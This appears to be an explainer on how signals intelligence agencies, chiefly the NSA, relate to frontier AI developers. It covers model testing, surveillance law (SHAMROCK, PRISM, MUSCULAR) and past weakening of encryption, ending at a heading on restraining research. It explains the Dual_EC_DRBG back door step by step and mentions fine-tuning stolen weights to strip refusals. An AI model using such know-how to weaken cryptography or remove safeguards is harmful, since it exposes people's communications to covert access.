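# Signals intelligence agencies and frontier AI: access, influence, secrecy and control

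## What is a signals intelligence agency, and why does it matter to AI?

A signals intelligence agency is a state body that intercepts communications and breaks codes, and usually also protects its own state's systems from others who do the same. The best known is the US National Security Agency (NSA). By early December 2026, the NSA was asking AI companies to stop research on breaking codes, which is part of its own work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at its request, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The companies have confirmed less on the record. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint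 statement that they were restricting their customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about such research. The NSA did not answer Reuters's request for comment.

### Interception, code-breaking and hacking

Signals intelligence, or SIGINT, is intelligence drawn from the electronic signals and systems of foreign targets. The NSA's *Signals Intelligence* defines these to include radars and weapons systems as well as communications. The law limits the NSA to information about international terrorists and foreign powers, organizations or persons. The agency cites two main legal bases for its work. Executive Order 12333 covers foreign intelligence in general. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires the NSA to get authorization when it compels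 US service providers to help collect communications inside the country, and a special court approves and oversees that collection.

Suppose a foreign ministry sends an encrypted email. An agency can intercept a copy by tapping the cable that carries it. The copy is unreadable, though the agency may still learn who wrote to whom and when. To read the email, the agency can try to break the code by finding a mathematical weakness in the encryption, finding a mistake in how the ministry applied it, or trying enough keys on enough computers. Or it can hack into the ministry's computer and read the email before it is encrypted, which works even if nobody can break the cipher. The NSA has an elite hacking group called Tailored Access Operations.

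AI affects interception, hacking and code-breaking. Interception produces more material than people can read, and David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, expects AI to speed up sorting that now takes days or weeks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. AI has already changed hacking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Code-breaking was the last of the three to be affected, and it is the one the NSA reportedly wants to restrict.

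### The dual mission

The NSA describes its field as cryptology, the making and breaking of codes, and includes both signals intelligence and cybersecurity under that heading. The agency therefore has a dual mission: to break other states' systems and to secure those of its own side. On the protective side, NSA staff supply troops with secure radio and wired links and produce the codes that secure US weapons systems. The agency also has special responsibility for national security systems, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) defines as those that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions.

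The two halves conflict because everyone buys much the same technology. Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in an operating system that both the Pentagon and a rival army use. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the rival can install the resulting fix too. If the agency keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to get into the rival's computers, but the Pentagon's remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds it. The agency could perhaps protect the Pentagon's computers secretly, but every hospital and bank with the same software would still be exposed.

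An agency that finds a weakness in an encryption standard faces the same choice, with higher stakes because one standard may protect most of the internet. AI also seems likely to make keeping a flaw secret riskier. If one laboratory's model can find the flaw, another country's model can probably find it a few months later, which shortens the time that only one agency knows about it.

The NSA has tried to deal with the tension by reorganizing. About ten years ago, it set out to merge its offensive and defensive organizations under a plan called NSA21. Current and former officials consider that plan a failure that created more bureaucratic confusion, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). Another reorganization began in September 2026. Matishak's anonymous sources expected five centers, including one for cybersecurity and one for AI,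 to replace the existing directorates and be fully working by January 2027.

### Who commands the NSA

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. It also belongs to the intelligence community, the group of US agencies that collect and analyze intelligence. Its director, Army General Joshua Rudd, therefore answers to both. The secretary of defense is above him in the chain of command, but the national intelligence budget, which also funds the CIA, provides most of the money for the NSA's strategic programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

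The Director of National Intelligence manages the intelligence community and advises the president on intelligence, but does not directly command the NSA. Jay Clayton, who holds the post, also leads President Trump's AI task force. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November, in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, that Clayton would also run that office until the Senate confirmed a permanent director. VandeHei, a reporter, infers that the NSA's quiet work on AI safety almost certainly helped Clayton get the task force role, and the inference is reasonable.

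Rudd also heads US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks, which dates from 2010 and shares a campus with the NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland. Having one officer lead both is known as the "dual hat" (not to be confused with the dual mission, which lies within the NSA). Members of Congress have questioned the arrangement since 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service*. In a statement for U.S. Cyber Command, Rudd has defended it as a source of unity of effort. It matters to AI companies because the officer whose agency measures how well a new model can hack also commands the forces with the most obvious use for that skill.

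### Classified information and security clearances

The US government classifies information as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Much signals intelligence is also kept in separate compartments, and even a person with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval to access one.

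A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. Within that limit, the holder may see only the information needed for a task. An agency or contractor must sponsor each applicant, and in all but rare cases the applicant must be a US citizen.

Companies that make fighter aircraft have worked under these rules for decades, but AI laboratories mostly have not. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, credited much of the strength of the US AI industry to scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs who had moved to the United States. The NSA is reportedly considering a clearance requirement for cryptography research, which could shut many such people out of the work. Reuters noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical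 science.

Classification can also keep a company from learning what the government has concluded about its product. The NSA uses a classified method to assess how well AI models can hack, and under the June 2026 rules it tells developers the result only "as appropriate".

### Models, weights and fine-tuning

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it with a program that processes enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's output is good. The weights are what the developer has paid for, and they fit in a file. Anyone who has a copy can run or change the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

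Most customers never get a copy of the AI model. They send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close an account. An intelligence agency has reasons to want a different arrangement. It will not send Top Secret material to an ordinary commercial server, and it does not want a company to be able to switch off a tool in the middle of an operation.

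Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An agency might use it to teach a model the vocabulary of a foreign missile program. A thief might use it to remove the model's trained refusal to help with cyberattacks, which is one reason stolen weights are worth more than a stolen password. Distillation is a way to copy some of a model's abilities without the weights, by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them.

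### Five roles towards an AI developer

An agency of this kind can stand in five relations to a company that builds AI:

- As a customer, it buys the use of models for its own work.
- As a tester, it examines models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before the public gets them.
- As a protector, it helps the company to keep foreign spies away from its weights and research.
- As a source of restrictions, it asks or orders the company not to study, publish or release something.
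- As a thief or saboteur, it steals from foreign developers or damages their work.

Much of the public evidence for these roles comes from June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, Trump told defense and intelligence agencies to change their purchasing so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. In the same memorandum, he told the NSA and other agencies to help protect willing companies through partnerships, which might include shared threat intelligence, help vetting staff, joint exercises in which friendly attackers probe a system, and better data center security. The testing role rests on Executive Order 14409, also from June. Under that order, companies may choose whether to hand over a model early, but not whether the NSA labels it a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking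 ability passes a classified threshold.

The evidence that the NSA restricts companies is weaker and comes mainly from anonymous accounts. Reuters could not determine whether the agency's proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The documents provide only partial evidence on theft and sabotage. In NSPM-11, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing foreign AI technologies, from chips to finished applications, where they threaten US security or competitiveness. Collection could mean stealing a Chinese laboratory's weights, reading its engineers' email, or just reading its published papers. The public text does not order the sabotage of a foreign developer, but Trump also provided for a classified annex. In NSM-25, the Biden administration judged that foreign states, in turn, "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American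 AI advances, and named research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as methods that competitors had used before.

One agency can hold several of these roles at once, and a company cannot easily deal with it in only one of them. A developer that gives the NSA a model to test is also showing that model to a possible buyer and to people whose job is to get into foreign networks.

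### The NSA's AI work before 2026

The NSA's formal role in AI began with protecting AI systems. On September 28, 2023, General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced an AI Security Center that would bring together its scattered work on the subject. Nakasone described AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing" (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). He also wanted to stop foreign actors from stealing American AI. An NSA study had already identified theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to a news report excerpted in *NSA AI Security Center* (Schneier, 2023). Nakasone put the new unit inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already worked with private companies on defense.

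A year later, Kristina Walter, who ran the Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that the NSA was forming a small number of partnerships with large frontier companies so that it could warn them when foreign states targeted or misused AI. Walter would not name the companies and insisted that the center's work with private firms had no part in US offensive operations, though outsiders have only the agency's word for that. Nakasone had by then retired from the NSA and joined OpenAI's board, but Walter said the team had not dealt with Nakasone as a board member.

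President Biden issued NSM-25 on October 24, 2024, dividing the testing of AI models between a civilian institute and the NSA. The AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to be the companies' main point of contact and to lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how far a model could speed up offensive cyber operations if misused. That deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office. Agencies that tested models had to share their results with the civilian institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

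Trump rescinded NSM-25 through NSPM-11. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". Classified testing of AI's hacking ability continued under Executive Order 14409. NSPM-11 did not preserve the central role of CAISI, the civilian institute. Trump did not address the memorandum to the secretary of commerce and gave CAISI no task in it. He instead assigned the Director of National Intelligence and the secretary of defense (acting through the director of the NSA) to propose standard methods for testing AI in national security. They had until early October 2026 to submit the methods for review, and the methods would be published only "where appropriate".

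## How did the NSA get access to technology companies' data?

The NSA has obtained technology companies' data in three ways. Some companies handed over copies when the government asked. Others obeyed legal orders they could not discuss publicly. In one known case, the agency copied traffic from companies' private cables without telling them. AI companies now hold records at least as revealing as telegrams or email, so this history gives some idea of what an agency could get from them, and on what terms.

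### The telegraph companies and SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, US military censors had access to all international telegrams. In August 1945, when that access was about to end, the Army sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies to keep supplying copies in secret. An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". After Western Union agreed, the Army's men returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company refusing. ITT's president gave in, and RCA's president was also willing. All three companies would cooperate only if the Attorney General considered it legal. This account comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 and had access to the Army's letters.

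The NSA took over the arrangement, codenamed SHAMROCK, when the agency was created in 1952, and ran it until it ended in May 1975. RCA and ITT gave the agency nearly all their international messages. Western Union's staff sorted the traffic themselves and microfilmed only certain foreign messages, which an NSA courier collected at about four each morning.

At first, government staff sorted RCA's paper tapes by hand to find the foreign messages. In the 1960s RCA and ITT moved to magnetic tape, and the NSA copied the reels and returned them the same day. Its computers could then sort all the messages, including by the names of Americans on its watch lists. In SHAMROCK's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies had made no new agreement with the agency. They believed it took only foreign traffic, but no official at any of them could remember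 asking the agency about this.

The program's legal basis was weak from the start. The NSA never got a warrant, and the Communications Act of 1934 forbade companies to disclose messages. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The Church Committee found no proof that the Attorney General gave the companies the assurance they wanted in 1945. In 1947 they demanded a promise that they would not be prosecuted. Defense Secretary James Forrestal gave one to ITT and RCA in the president's name, but warned that it could not bind his successors. In 1948 Forrestal's office tried to get Congress to legalize the program. A Senate committee approved the change in a closed session, but the office did not want a debate on the Senate floor, and the bill apparently went no further. The companies got one more spoken assurance in 1949 and, as far as anyone told the Church Committee, none in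 the program's remaining 26 years.

Very few people in the companies knew about SHAMROCK, and those who did were mostly mid-level executives who assumed that somebody had checked the arrangement when it began. None of the companies could find a written agreement, and some RCA employees in Washington thought they were helping the FBI. In *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, Snider (1999), the committee investigator who uncovered the program, writes that even the NSA's deputy director could go years without hearing about it.

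The committee learned of this in May 1975 from the CIA's list of its own possible abuses, which mentioned an office in New York where the NSA copied telegrams. The NSA put off the committee's questions until newspapers printed parts of the story. Senator Frank Church read the findings aloud that November, over the Ford administration's objections. Snider had recommended leaving out the companies' names, arguing that the companies had acted out of patriotism and without payment, and that exposure would make others less willing to help. The committee's chief counsel replied that the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy.

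The NSA's reported requests that AI companies pause code-breaking research somewhat resemble the Army's informal approach to telegraph companies in 1945, although a pause does not expose the AI companies' customers. SHAMROCK shows why informal deals in general are risky. The NSA completely changed how it used the telegrams while the telegraph companies kept handing them over, and there was no contract or court order that anyone could have checked the new use against.

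### Room 641A and the immunity of 2008

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, partly in response to such revelations. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration bypassed the law. It began collecting telecommunications data in bulk where one party to the communication was abroad and one had suspected terrorist links, because it thought FISA's procedures were too burdensome, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

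In an AT&T building in San Francisco, optical splitters divided the light in fiber-optic cables that carried internet traffic, creating two copies. One copy went on to its destination and the other went into a locked room, 641A, which held equipment for analyzing large volumes of traffic. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician who saw part of this setup, concluded that the room was for the NSA, based on AT&T's wiring documents and the agency's role in clearing a colleague to work there.

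The companies had letters stating that the president had authorized the surveillance. According to a 2007 Senate Intelligence Committee report, nearly all the letters added that the Attorney General had found it lawful. One letter, covering less than 60 days, said only that the president's lawyer had found it lawful. The New York Times exposed the warrantless surveillance in December 2005. Klein took the AT&T documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which sued the company in January 2006 on behalf of its customers.

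In July 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. In 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss such suits if the Attorney General certified that the company had received a written assurance of this kind. The judge dismissed the case under the Act in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to revive it in 2012.

The same act created Section 702, which authorized the government to continue much of the surveillance of foreigners that it had begun without court approval. It also protected companies from lawsuits for complying. RCA and ITT had asked for similar protection in 1947, but Forrestal gave them a promise he could not guarantee. This history suggests that cooperating first and getting the law changed later can work for a company that receives a government request today, though AT&T spent over two years in court without knowing whether it would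 work.

### PRISM and Section 702

The case for Section 702 was that foreign targets had begun to use American internet services. A terrorist in Yemen with a US email account could be outside the country while the messages sat on a server in California. Under the 1978 law the government generally had to show a court probable cause for each target whose messages it wanted from US systems. Section 702 replaced that with yearly approval of a whole program. PRISM is the NSA's name for the part that gets data from internet companies, and it works in four steps:

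1. **Certification.** The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit the program's rules to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The rules cover how agencies choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they collect. The court can approve them for up to a year, and does not rule on individual targets.
2. **Directive.** The government then orders a company to help. The company can challenge the order in the same court, and the court can hold it in contempt if it refuses to obey.
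3. **Selector.** NSA analysts choose a target, who must be a non-American reasonably believed to be abroad, and an identifier that the target uses, such as an email address.
4. **Delivery.** The FBI passes the selector to the company, which hands over communications to and from that account. The NSA receives them all, and the CIA and FBI can get a portion.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an estimate by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that the program had 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies hold messages from more people than that, because every target writes to others. When one of those people is American, lawyers call the collection "incidental". The FBI can search the collected data for an American's messages without a warrant.

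A second part of the program, "upstream" collection, compels the companies that run the internet's main cables to help the NSA intercept communications. It provides a legal basis for roughly the kind of interception Klein described.

The public learned of PRISM in June 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave agency documents to journalists. The slides listed nine companies, beginning with Microsoft in 2007 and ending with Apple in 2012. The Guardian and The Washington Post at first reported that the NSA had direct access to the companies' servers, which the companies denied. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, later described the more limited procedure above. Lawyers and some engineers at each company had known about the orders, which secrecy rules kept them from discussing, but apparently had not known the name PRISM.

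Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under a short-lived predecessor law of 2007, and lost in the surveillance court in 2008. The government had threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo could not tell its users about most of this until the courts unsealed the papers in 2014.

### MUSCULAR and the private cables

While the NSA was sending Google and Yahoo orders through PRISM, it was also taking their data without orders through MUSCULAR, a program it ran with its British counterpart, GCHQ. Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani reported this in The Washington Post in October 2013, again using Snowden's documents.

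Google and Yahoo kept copies of users' data in several countries and moved it between data centers over private fiber-optic links. They encrypted traffic between users and their servers, but not traffic on these internal links. GCHQ copied the internal traffic at a point outside the United States and stored it in a system that could hold three to five days' worth. NSA software then decoded the companies' internal data formats and filtered out what the agency wanted. A hand-drawn NSA sketch has a smiley face at the place where Google removed the encryption. In one 30-day period around the end of 2012, this program sent about 181 million records to the NSA's headquarters.

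Because the collection was abroad, the NSA could rely on Executive Order 12333 and did not need a certification from the surveillance court. Google said it had not known about the collection and was outraged. But an unnamed telecommunications company probably did know, since the documents referred to it as providing access to the cable. MUSCULAR therefore seems to have combined two of the routes, because the access was covert for Google and Yahoo and voluntary, or perhaps compelled, for whoever controlled the cable.

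### What companies did after 2013

Encryption was the most effective response. Google had already sped up the encryption of its internal links before the MUSCULAR story appeared. Yahoo announced in November 2013 that it would do the same, and finished the following spring. Microsoft also promised to encrypt traffic between its data centers, and its general counsel compared government snooping to sophisticated malware. These measures made data copied from cables much less useful, but they didn't affect PRISM, because a company that holds the keys can still decrypt an account's data when it gets a directive.

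Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn also asked the surveillance court for permission to publish how many national security orders they received. In January 2014 they settled with the Justice Department for the right to publish ranges, such as 0 to 999. A 2015 law allowed somewhat narrower ranges. Twitter sued to publish exact numbers and lost after nine years, when the Supreme Court declined to hear its case in January 2024.

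Under the 2015 law, a company that receives its first order for a new product or service must leave that order out of its published figures for 540 days. A chatbot developer could therefore publish a truthful report showing no orders under Section 702 more than a year after receiving one.

### Congress lets the law expire

Congress has always given Section 702 an end date. In April 2024 it renewed the law for two years, added the international drug trade to the subjects that count as foreign intelligence, and permanently banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. It also widened the definition of the companies that must help.

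The renewal due in April 2026 failed. Congress first extended the law by ten days. On April 29 the House passed a three-year extension by 235 votes to 191, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). The Senate would not take it up, according to The Washington Times (2026), and both chambers passed another short extension instead, to June 12. In early June, seven Republicans joined Democrats in the Senate to block a further extension, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House failed to pass a short extension on June 11, and the law expired the next day.

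The main dispute was whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. By the FBI's count, it made 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. President Trump made agreement harder by choosing Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, to run the intelligence community temporarily. Democratic support for the law then collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

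Collection continued because the surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March, and the 2008 act keeps existing orders in force until they expire, on March 17, 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) adds that the companies remain protected from lawsuits, and that the surveillance court ruled in 2008, under similar wording, that a company must obey a directive even after the underlying law has expired. If Congress does nothing by March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and it could hardly do that for 350,000 people.

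Supporters hoped to renew the law before the new Congress arrived in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warning that a renewal in 2027 would produce "a very different 702". One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, but as of November 18 it was unclear whether that would happen.

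In June, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. That would be closer to the approach of 2001, since the president would act first and Congress might follow. Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333, such as MUSCULAR, never depended on Section 702 and has no end date.

### Could an AI company receive a directive?

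The law very probably covers users' conversations with chatbots. Even before 2024, it applied to any company that offered the public computer storage or processing over a network. A chatbot that processes a user's text on the company's servers and saves the result seems to fit that description. Google and Microsoft, which both appeared in the PRISM slides, now run chatbots.

The 2024 change matters more for the businesses behind the chatbot. It expanded the definition to include any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. That could include the owner of a data center where an AI company rents space. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) criticized the change for covering "a dizzying range" of companies and organizations. The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use the change only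 for the type of provider that had prompted it, but that promise is not part of the statute. The New York Times reported that the provider was a data center operator. A Senate bill would narrow the definition again.

Suppose the NSA wants to monitor a missile engineer in Iran who uses an American chatbot. The agency could send the developer the engineer's email address and receive the stored conversations, perhaps with uploaded files. It could not order the developer to search everyone's conversations for the engineer's name, because it is banned from collecting messages that only mention a target. It also could not target an American user, but it would receive an American's email if the engineer had pasted it into the chat.

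A company can hand over only the data it has kept. Messaging apps can protect their users with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. This is hard to do for a chatbot, because the model normally has to process unencrypted text on the developer's servers. Deleting conversations quickly is probably the better protection for chatbot users.

Directives that existed on June 12 remain in force despite the expiry, but it is less clear whether the government could issue one to a company that had never received any. The government might argue that the March certification still allows new directives, and a company might dispute that.

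### Model weights and unreleased models

Section 702 is poorly suited to obtaining an American company's model weights. It allows the government to collect foreign intelligence by targeting foreigners abroad, and an American company is not foreign and is usually not a suspect. The wider definition adopted in 2024 requires more companies to help with this surveillance, but it does not allow the NSA to collect the companies' own property. An unreleased model with no outside users is even further from the law's purpose.

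If a foreign laboratory, such as a Chinese one, stored a model with an American cloud company, the laboratory could perhaps be a lawful target, and its stored files could include the weights. The government would still have to show that the weights counted as foreign intelligence and fell within a certification, which might not be difficult for a model with military uses.

The covert route could in principle reach the weights of American models, since companies copy them between data centers and some of those are abroad. But in MUSCULAR the NSA was seeking users' messages and not targeting Google itself. Taking Google's own model would mean targeting an American company, which requires the Attorney General's approval under Executive Order 12333. It would also be harder now that the large companies encrypt their internal links. An agency that wants to examine an American model before release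 can much more easily ask the developer for it.

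## How have agencies influenced encryption standards and research?

Signals intelligence agencies have both strengthened and weakened public encryption, and in the 1970s the NSA appears to have done both to the same cipher. Agencies have advised on standards, secretly owned a manufacturer and tried to limit what researchers could publish.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 and again in 1974, the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency now called NIST, asked for a cipher to protect the US government's unclassified data. IBM submitted one, and the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it. The result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), became a federal standard in 1977 and later the most widely used cipher in the world, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*.

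A DES key is a string of 56 bits, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Anyone who can try them all can read any message, and each bit removed from the key halves the work. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), drawing on a declassified NSA history, writes that the NSA later tried to get IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56. Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim was to protect companies from their competitors but not from a country that made a dedicated effort.

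In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation spent less than $250,000 building a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It found a DES key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. The table shows how long this machine would have needed to try every key of a given length.

| Key length | Origin | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | The NSA's proposal | 281 trillion | 52 minutes |
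| 56 bits | DES | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | IBM's position | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | IBM's original version | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

Experts had disagreed about how soon such a machine would be practical. At a 1976 workshop, the bureau's officials said their existing computers would need 17,000 years to search all the keys. Most participants thought a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million and take between six months and ten years to do it. One predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), which reports these estimates, concluded that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough but had not tampered with the design.

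The rest of the cipher was stronger than outsiders suspected. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and each round uses eight tables, called S-boxes, that replace six bits with four. IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen the tables, because the NSA had asked it not to, and many people suspected a trap door. Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables at IBM, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that they were meant to resist an attack called differential cryptanalysis. IBM's team knew of the attack by 1974, but academic researchers did not publish it until around 1990.

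In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher combines both messages with the same key bits before each table lookup, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. If a table often turns one input difference into the same output difference, the attacker can follow a likely pattern through the rounds and work back to the key. IBM therefore required that no more than 8 of the 32 pairs with a given input difference produce the same output difference. This limits the attacker's chance at each table to one in four. If the tables behave independently, a pattern that involves 20 of them has at most a one in 4^20 chance, or about one in a trillion. The researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir estimated that their attack on the full cipher would need about 160 trillion chosen messages, which made it impractical.

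It is unclear how much credit the NSA deserves. Coppersmith describes the work as IBM's, while the Senate committee found that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the tables. Richard George, who helped evaluate DES for the NSA, said decades later that the agency had wanted the cipher to be as strong as possible because US banks and the government would use it, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). His account is consistent with the strength of the tables but not with the short key.

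Shortening the key is a crude way to weaken a cipher because it helps every state that can afford a machine to try all the possible keys. The Soviet Union could have built one to read American banks' messages. To avoid this problem, an agency needs a weakness that only it can use.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

In 1987 Congress made NIST responsible for protecting the government's unclassified systems, partly because the NSA's plan to stop endorsing DES products had alarmed banks. NIST still relied on the NSA for technical advice, and its June 2006 standard for generating random numbers included an NSA design, Dual_EC_DRBG.

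Encryption needs random numbers, mainly to make keys. A computer collects a small amount of real randomness and uses a generator to produce many more numbers from it. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, which changes after each output. Anyone who learns the state can predict later outputs, including future keys.

Dual_EC_DRBG has two public constants, P and Q. They are points on an elliptic curve, for which mathematicians have defined a way of adding points together. To multiply a point by a whole number, a computer adds the point to itself that many times. This is easy to do and practically impossible to undo, so a person who sees Q and the multiple sQ cannot work out s. The generator works as follows:

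1. It multiplies Q by the state, s. It takes the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest.
2. It multiplies P by s. The horizontal coordinate of that point becomes the new state.
3. It repeats both steps for the next output.

The back door works if the designer chose P and Q so that P = dQ and kept the number d secret. From one output, the designer can recover the point sQ by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, whose horizontal coordinate is the generator's next state. Anyone else would have to find d from P and Q, which is practically impossible.

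In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe testing the attack on real software. They and their colleagues did not know the NSA's d, so they replaced the constants with ones whose d they knew. They then used a small computing cluster to break encrypted web connections. The attack took about two seconds against one version of a widely used library from RSA Security and up to three hours against Microsoft's library.

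Several people noticed the problem before the public did. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the design at a NIST workshop, replied that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of generating Q and had told him not to discuss it publicly. Two researchers at the company Certicom had found the attack by January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to an American standards committee that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way". NIST let users choose their own constants but refused to certify products that used them.

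In August 2007 Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, explained the possible back door in a short talk at a cryptography conference. NIST kept the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number. RSA Security had made the generator the default in its library, although most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use one so slow and suspicious. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that included making it the default. RSA denied ever intending to weaken its products.

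In September 2013 The New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately advised against using the algorithm. In April 2014 it removed the algorithm from a draft revision of the standard (NIST, 2014). The final version, published in June 2015, also omitted it, nearly eight years after the public warning.

Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept d. In April 2014, Bernstein and colleagues posted the results of their test, in which they generated their own constants and showed that the attack worked in practice. A month later, George said that no critic had yet met a challenge to do this. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, called the agency's continued support for the algorithm after 2007 regrettable. Cryptographers replied in a letter published by Notices of the AMS (2015) that Wertheimer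 had never directly denied the back door. The rejected alternative for Q, the reported memos and the reported payment together make an innocent explanation unlikely.

NIST's dependence on the NSA was a large part of the problem. In a draft of the standard, Kelsey wrote that the mathematics was beyond "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from people including "the NSA guys". A civilian body that has to accept a classified judgment about an AI model could become similarly dependent.

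Someone else later exploited the design. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own Q, and in December 2015 it disclosed that it had found unauthorized code in its software. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) traced a change of Q to 2012. The intruder had little to build, because the firewalls already contained a generator that could hide a back door. Whoever chose the new Q could have decrypted customers' traffic.

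### Crypto AG

Owning the manufacturer gives an agency even more control. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships. From 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly owned the company. They rigged the machines so that the NSA and the BND could break the codes. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) bases this account on internal CIA and BND histories. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

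The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they suspected the company's ties to the West. The operation therefore worked best against neutral countries and allies. The BND left in the early 1990s, fearing exposure, but the CIA continued until 2018.

The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight body, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, later confirmed the foreign ownership and the weak machines. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known about both since autumn 1993. The service collected technical details so that it could break the codes too, and for years it did not tell the ministers in charge. The oversight body believes Switzerland's own government never received weak machines, and noted that Swiss officials could check the devices they bought. Most foreign customers had no comparable access to the company's designs.

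### Attempts to restrain research

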